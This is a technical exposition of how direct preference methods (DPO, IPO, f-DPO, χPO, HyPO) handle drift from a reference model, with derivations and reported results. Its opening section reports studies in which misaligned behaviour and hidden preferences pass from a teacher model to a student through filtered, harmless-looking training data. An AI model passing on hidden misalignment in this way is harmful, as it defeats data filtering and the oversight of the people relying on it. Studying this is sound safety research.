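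Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this with harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned a safe model on harmful answers of one narrow kind, such as medical advice, and used the fine-tuned model as the teacher. The student started from the same safe model and trained on harmless prompts. For the two methods that use teacher text, they first removed any harmful answers from that text. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students gave coherent but harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. The original model gave such answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers did so 83.3% of the time.

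| Training | Varied everyday prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on teacher text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Forward KL on teacher text, full vocabulary | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Reverse KL on student text, sampled tokens | 67.2% | 24.5% |

(Another table in the paper gives 28.0% for forward KL on maths problems.)

The student in the last row was never trained on text the teacher had written. To test whether reverse KL was only making the student's own rare harmful answers more common, Askin and colleagues removed harmful student answers before each update. This left 80–85% of the samples, and the students became just as misaligned, so the scores on harmless tokens were enough to shift the student's behaviour elsewhere.

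The prompts made far more difference than the training method. The teacher mattered most for where the harm appeared. When one misaligned model wrote the answers and another scored them, the student's pattern of harmful behaviour followed that of the scoring model. Good behaviour carried over too, since a safe teacher returned misaligned students to nearly their original level under all three methods. The experiment changed the direction of KL and the source of the text together, so their effects can't be separated.

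The student and teacher shared a starting model in these runs, but transfer does not require that. Tang and Anand (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave teachers a preference for an animal and trained students either on numbers the teachers had written or on the students' own text, scored by the teachers. The preference transferred between models that differed in initial weights, training data, size or architecture. It transferred more consistently when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. With a loss over only the top K tokens, removing the animal words reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it when student and teacher came from the same model.

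## What do direct preference methods penalise?

Direct preference methods penalise changes in the odds between the two answers in a training pair, but not most other drift from the reference model. They train a language model on pairs of answers that people have ranked, without a separate reward model and usually without new samples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), from the reverse-KL objective. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in DPO's use of a reference model. That description is accurate for the ideal case in the derivation, but much less accurate for a loss computed on real data.

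### A loss with no KL in it

Under a reverse-KL penalty, the best policy π* is the reference reweighted by exp(R/β). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Reward models usually assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer y_w to answer y_l is σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the unknown Z(x) cancels in the difference. DPO puts the policy in place of π* and makes the observed choices as probable as possible:

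loss = −log σ(β · h), where h = log u(y_w) − log u(y_l)

Here u is π/π_ref, as before. Training averages this loss over the pairs rather than over answers sampled from the policy, so the loss contains no estimate of KL. If the policy became a hundred times less likely to give either answer in a pair, h and the loss would stay the same.

The gradient of the loss is −β · σ(−βh) · (∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)). The weight σ(−βh) starts at 0.5 and shrinks slowly as the gap h grows. At β = 0.1, it is still 0.27 when h is 10, although the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of 22,000. The weight never becomes negative, so a pair never reduces its own gap, and only pairs that people ranked the other way can do that. If people always prefer one answer, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite reward gap. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains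 that the policy then overfits whatever the value of β.

### Both listed answers can become rarer

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: curt, polite and effusive. The training pairs compare only the curt and polite answers, and people choose the polite one. The two policies in the table have the same gap, h = 4, and therefore the same loss.

| | Reference | Separate scores | One shared weight |
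|---|---|---|---|
| Curt (rejected) | 45% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Polite (preferred) | 45% | 95.4% | 7.6% |
| Effusive (not in the data) | 10% | 2.9% | 92.3% |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 0.62 | 1.91 |

In the first policy, each answer has its own adjustable score. Training raises the polite answer's score, lowers the curt answer's score by the same amount, and leaves the effusive answer's score unchanged. In the second policy, a single weight controls warmth, so making the polite answer more likely relative to the curt one also makes the effusive answer more likely relative to the polite one. As this weight grows, the loss keeps falling and the probability of the effusive answer approaches 100%.

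When each answer has its own score, the preferred answer always gains probability. Both answers in a pair can become less likely only when answers share weights, as they do in every language model. The example is adapted from *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), which also reports a simulation with 100 answers described by 16 features. The pairs covered only half the answers and left out the best one. Under both DPO and online reinforcement learning, the preferred answers became less likely on average, while the best answer became more likely.

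A fall in the probability of preferred answers is therefore not a fault in itself. If people would like the effusive answer even more, the model has generalised well. But the pairs contain no information about whether they would, and the loss is the same if they would hate it. In a second simulation by Song and colleagues, with 500 unrelated answers, the average probability of answers outside the data also rose, although nothing linked them to the preferred ones.

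### What finite data leave open

The derivation requires β · log(π/π_ref) to match the true reward, up to a constant, for every possible answer. Song and colleagues call this unrealistic, because a finite dataset can at best make the error small on average over answers like those in the data. The preference pairs also may not come from the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues had no access to the model that generated a public dataset, they trained a reference model on the dataset's preferred answers to reduce this mismatch.

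A DPO policy can have a small average reward error on the reference's answers and still drift far from the reference. Suppose the reference gives two answers and never gives a third, β is 0.1, and the rewards implied by the DPO policy are too low by 0.01 for both known answers. The policy then gives each of them e^(−0.1) times as often as π* does, and the remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to the third answer. The mean squared reward error on the reference's answers is only 0.0001, but the reverse KL is infinite because the reference never gives the third answer. Song and colleagues use this construction to prove that accuracy on the data does not guarantee any level of performance for DPO on the penalised objective.

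A real language model gives every answer some probability, so its KL stays finite, but it can still be very large. If the third answer had a log-probability of −700 under the reference, giving it 9.5% of the time would add more than 60 nats to the KL. The proof shows that such a policy can fit the data, but it doesn't show that training will produce one.

DPO has a guarantee under global coverage, which requires that no policy gives any answer more than C times as often as the reference does. DPO's shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to C · √ε, where ε is the mean squared reward error. For a language model, C is enormous because some strings of tokens have almost no probability under the reference.

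Online training needs less. Suppose the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′. The best policy for that reward must score at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference, which has a KL of zero:

E_π[reward] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[reward]

If the reward stays between −R′ and R′, its averages under the trained policy π and the reference π_ref differ by at most 2R′. If the KL penalty is also averaged over the policy's own answers, and training ends with the penalised objective at least as high as it started, then KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β. DPO has no matching bound because nothing limits its implied reward, β · log(π/π_ref), on answers outside the training data.

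The online bound is loose, allowing a KL of 20 nats when R′ = 1 and β = 0.1. The performance guarantee replaces C with the largest ratio π/π_ref among policies within that KL, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio can still be exponentially large. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* defines the same kind of local coverage for forward KL. That version would usually protect less against new behaviour, since forward KL penalises increases in the probability of rare answers so little.

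### How far must the listed answers move?

Several methods keep DPO's pairs and change the price of a large ratio. Wang and colleagues generalised DPO to other divergences by replacing log u with f′(u), the marginal penalty from the function f that defines the divergence:

loss = −log σ(β · f′(u(y_w)) − β · f′(u(y_l)))

This version, f-DPO, requires an f′ that has an inverse and is undefined at zero, which excludes plain chi-squared and total variation. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead keeps the log ratios but replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

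loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), by Huang and colleagues, uses u + log u in place of log u.

Suppose people prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, and β is 0.1. The table shows how far one answer's probability must move to minimise the loss if the other's stays at its reference value.

| Method | Only the preferred answer rises | Only the rejected answer falls |
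|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.5 billion times | 3.5 billion times |
| IPO | 55 times | 55 times |
| f-DPO, Jensen–Shannon | Not enough at any size | 7 billion times |
| f-DPO, forward KL | Not enough at any size | 23 times |
| χPO | 20 times | 1.3 billion times |

(The Jensen–Shannon row uses the scaling in the paper by Wang and colleagues, and the β in IPO weighs KL against a win probability instead of a reward.) When the marginal penalty rises steeply, a modest increase in an answer's probability already implies a high reward, so the pressure to raise it further is weaker. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon cap the marginal penalty for raising an answer's probability, so the model can represent a strong preference only by making the rejected answer less likely.

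DPO and IPO are both forms of generalised preference optimisation, whose loss is a convex function of βh. Near the reference, the DPO loss is approximately log 2 − βh/2 + (βh)²/8, so like IPO it has a squared term that resists drift. As h grows, the approximation fails and DPO's resistance disappears, whereas IPO's squared loss pushes h back down once it exceeds the target.

*Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) shows that when the pairs come from the reference, IPO's squared regulariser amounts to the variance of log u over the reference's answers, which is still not a KL penalty. In the earlier four-answer example, this variance is 7.7 for Policy 1, which dropped the common answer B, and 0.03 for Policy 2, which made the rare answer D a hundred times more common. IPO therefore penalises losing common behaviour far more than gaining rare behaviour, and this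 imbalance is even greater than forward KL's.

IPO's fixed target can also leave a wrong ranking in place. With β = 0.1 and unanimous choices, the loss reaches zero once training has raised the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the reference favoured the rejected answer by more than that, the trained model will still favour it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) works out this case.

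According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), IPO has a single best policy when data is plentiful and comes from a sampler that gives every answer some probability. That policy maximises the chance of beating the sampler's answers, minus a reverse-KL penalty, so the result depends on the sampler as well as the reference policy. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that, with the pairs available in practice, IPO controls the odds between the two answers in a pair but not the probability of each, so many policies fit equally well. Song and colleagues prove that IPO can fail in the same way as DPO when coverage is incomplete.

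The evidence on f-DPO shows a trade-off between accuracy and variety. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The last column is the number of different two-word sequences in the answers divided by the total number.

| Divergence | Alignment accuracy | Entropy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
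| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Forward KL gave the most variety but much lower accuracy. β has no common scale across divergences, so the models may have learned different amounts overall. That could explain part of the result, since a model that hardly changes easily keeps its variety.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues wanted to use chi-squared because it limits reward error, but the optimal policy under chi-squared alone can give an answer zero probability, which breaks the step that solves for the reward. They fixed this by adding reverse KL. The combined function is ½(u − 1)² + u log u, and its slope is u + log u. χPO therefore only has to replace DPO's link function with this slope, a one-line change, and clip the gap between the two implied rewards.

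Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π′. For a suitable β and with high probability, the shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to

√(C(π′) · log(N/δ) / n), where C(π′) = E_π′[π′/π_ref]

Here n is the number of pairs, N the number of policies in the model class, and δ the permitted chance of failure. C(π′) equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of π′ from the reference. χPO therefore competes with any policy that the reference covers well, even if the reference covers others badly, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a class that contains the best policy, and implied rewards that stay bounded. The bound's hidden constant grows exponentially with the range of the true reward.

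KL is too weak for this result because the penalty's bias is small only when β is small. At small β, reverse KL lets an answer's probability rise by a factor of up to e^(1/β), far above χPO's limit of about 1 + 1/β.

An example from the paper shows the difference. The reference gives a safe answer 50% of the time, two rare answers 5% each, and a useless answer 40%. The safe answer has a true reward of 0.5, one rare answer has 1, and the other two answers have 0. The model class allows only two reward functions, which disagree about which rare answer is good. With ten pairs, there is a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, in which case the data cannot show which reward function is right. The table gives the result at β = 0.1 when training picks the wrong reward function.

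| | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Bad rare answer | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| True average reward | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO makes every answer in the data less likely here, including the safe one. Huang and colleagues extend the construction to show that DPO fails for every value of β, and that adding supervised training on the reference model's answers, in effect a forward-KL penalty, does not fix the problem.

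Changing the link function does not by itself penalise unlisted answers. In the shared-weight example, where the effusive answer reaches 92%, the χPO loss is also 0.51, because both listed answers have become rarer and u + log u is then close to log u. The theorem excludes extreme versions of this drift by assuming that implied rewards are bounded for all answers, but the clip in the loss applies only to the answers in the pairs.

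Huang and colleagues trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare the summaries with a baseline. The table gives win rates over three seeds.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting (first row), the difference between DPO and χPO is within the noise. Their best results are therefore about equal, but χPO tolerates a small β and long training much better. Part of this advantage comes from stronger regularisation overall, since χPO adds a second penalty at the same β, and its policies stayed closer to the reference in KL.

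### Adding KL on fresh samples

A more direct remedy is to let the policy generate answers during training and penalise their log ratios. Song and colleagues do this in Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which minimises the DPO loss plus λ · KL(π‖π_ref). The KL term has the same gradient as k1 in the reward, which is the correct gradient for reverse KL.

The extra KL term restores a penalty on unlisted answers once the policy starts to give them. In the shared-weight example with λ = 0.1, the combined loss is lowest when the polite answer has 51%, the effusive one 31% and the curt one 19%. Without the KL term, the effusive answer's probability would keep rising towards 100%. The penalty does not measure whether the effusive answer is good, and like any penalty on the policy's own samples, it has little effect on answers that the policy has almost stopped giving.

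Song and colleagues tested HyPO on the same summarisation task, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat with DPO lowered its score on the MT-Bench conversation test from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO also had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for answer length, 30.7% against DPO's 28.4%.

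Unlike DPO, HyPO has to generate text throughout training, but it still needs no reward model, value network or new human labels. Its win rates on summarisation remained below PPO's, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than the reward implied by a policy. If so, fresh samples for the penalty provide only part of the benefit of online training.

### Where the predicted ranking did not appear

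*Beyond RLHF* (2025) compares offline and online methods within one theory. It assumes that preferences come from an ideal language model, with people choosing between two answers in proportion to that model's probabilities raised to a power γ. The aim is to recover the ideal model from n pairs, and the paper bounds the KL from the ideal model to the trained one for three methods:

- Preference likelihood, a relative of DPO, fits the policy to the pairs. Its bound is proportional to C_π · log N_π / (γ²n).
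- Preference distillation trains a reward model, then fits the policy to the choices which that reward model predicts. It has the same bound.
- Reverse-KL training, a relative of ordinary training on human feedback (RLHF) with an added entropy term, has a bound proportional to log N_π / n + C_r · log N_r / (γ²n).

N_π and N_r are the numbers of possible policies and reward models. C_π and C_r measure coverage, which is how many times larger the squared reward error can be on the ideal model's answers than on the answers in the data. C_π is the value for the worst policy, and C_r is the value for the worst reward model. If reward models form a smaller and simpler class than policies, C_r and N_r are smaller than C_π and N_π, and reverse-KL training has the best bound. Reverse-KL training updates the policy using the policy's own answers, so poor coverage in the preference pairs harms only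 the reward model. The bounds don't include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, though the experiments did.

The table shows the summarisation results, with win rates judged by GPT-4 and reverse KL in nats.

| Method | Pythia 2.8B, win rate | KL | Pythia 6.9B, win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3% | 64 | 55.6% | 54 |
| Preference likelihood with KL | 49.1% | 31 | 59.0% | 24 |
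| Preference distillation | 73.8% | 28 | 83.9% | 29 |
| RLHF | 72.0% | 25 | 82.0% | 24 |
| Reverse-KL training | 73.0% | 26 | 84.0% | 24 |

The predicted advantage of reverse-KL training over distillation did not appear at either size. The largest gap, about 25 points, was between distillation and preference likelihood, which have the same bound. The bounds are upper limits, so methods that share one can still perform very differently. Adding an explicit KL term to DPO halved its drift but raised its win rate by only two to three points, so on this task, a reward model seems to matter much more than limiting KL.

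Even that pattern changed with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat. On the Arena Hard benchmark, DPO scored 45.1% and preference likelihood 46.5%, compared with 41.9% for distillation. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, distillation scored highest, at 54.5%, followed by preference likelihood at 53.2% and DPO at 44.7%.

An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues goes against the theoretical case for online training. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and plotted reward against divergence. DPO and its f-DPO variants achieved more reward at a given divergence than PPO, although PPO had access to the true reward. Adding a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty to PPO's reward also made training unstable, because the penalty's values fluctuated so much. The coverage theorems assume that online training finds its optimum, which PPO apparently failed to do in these runs.
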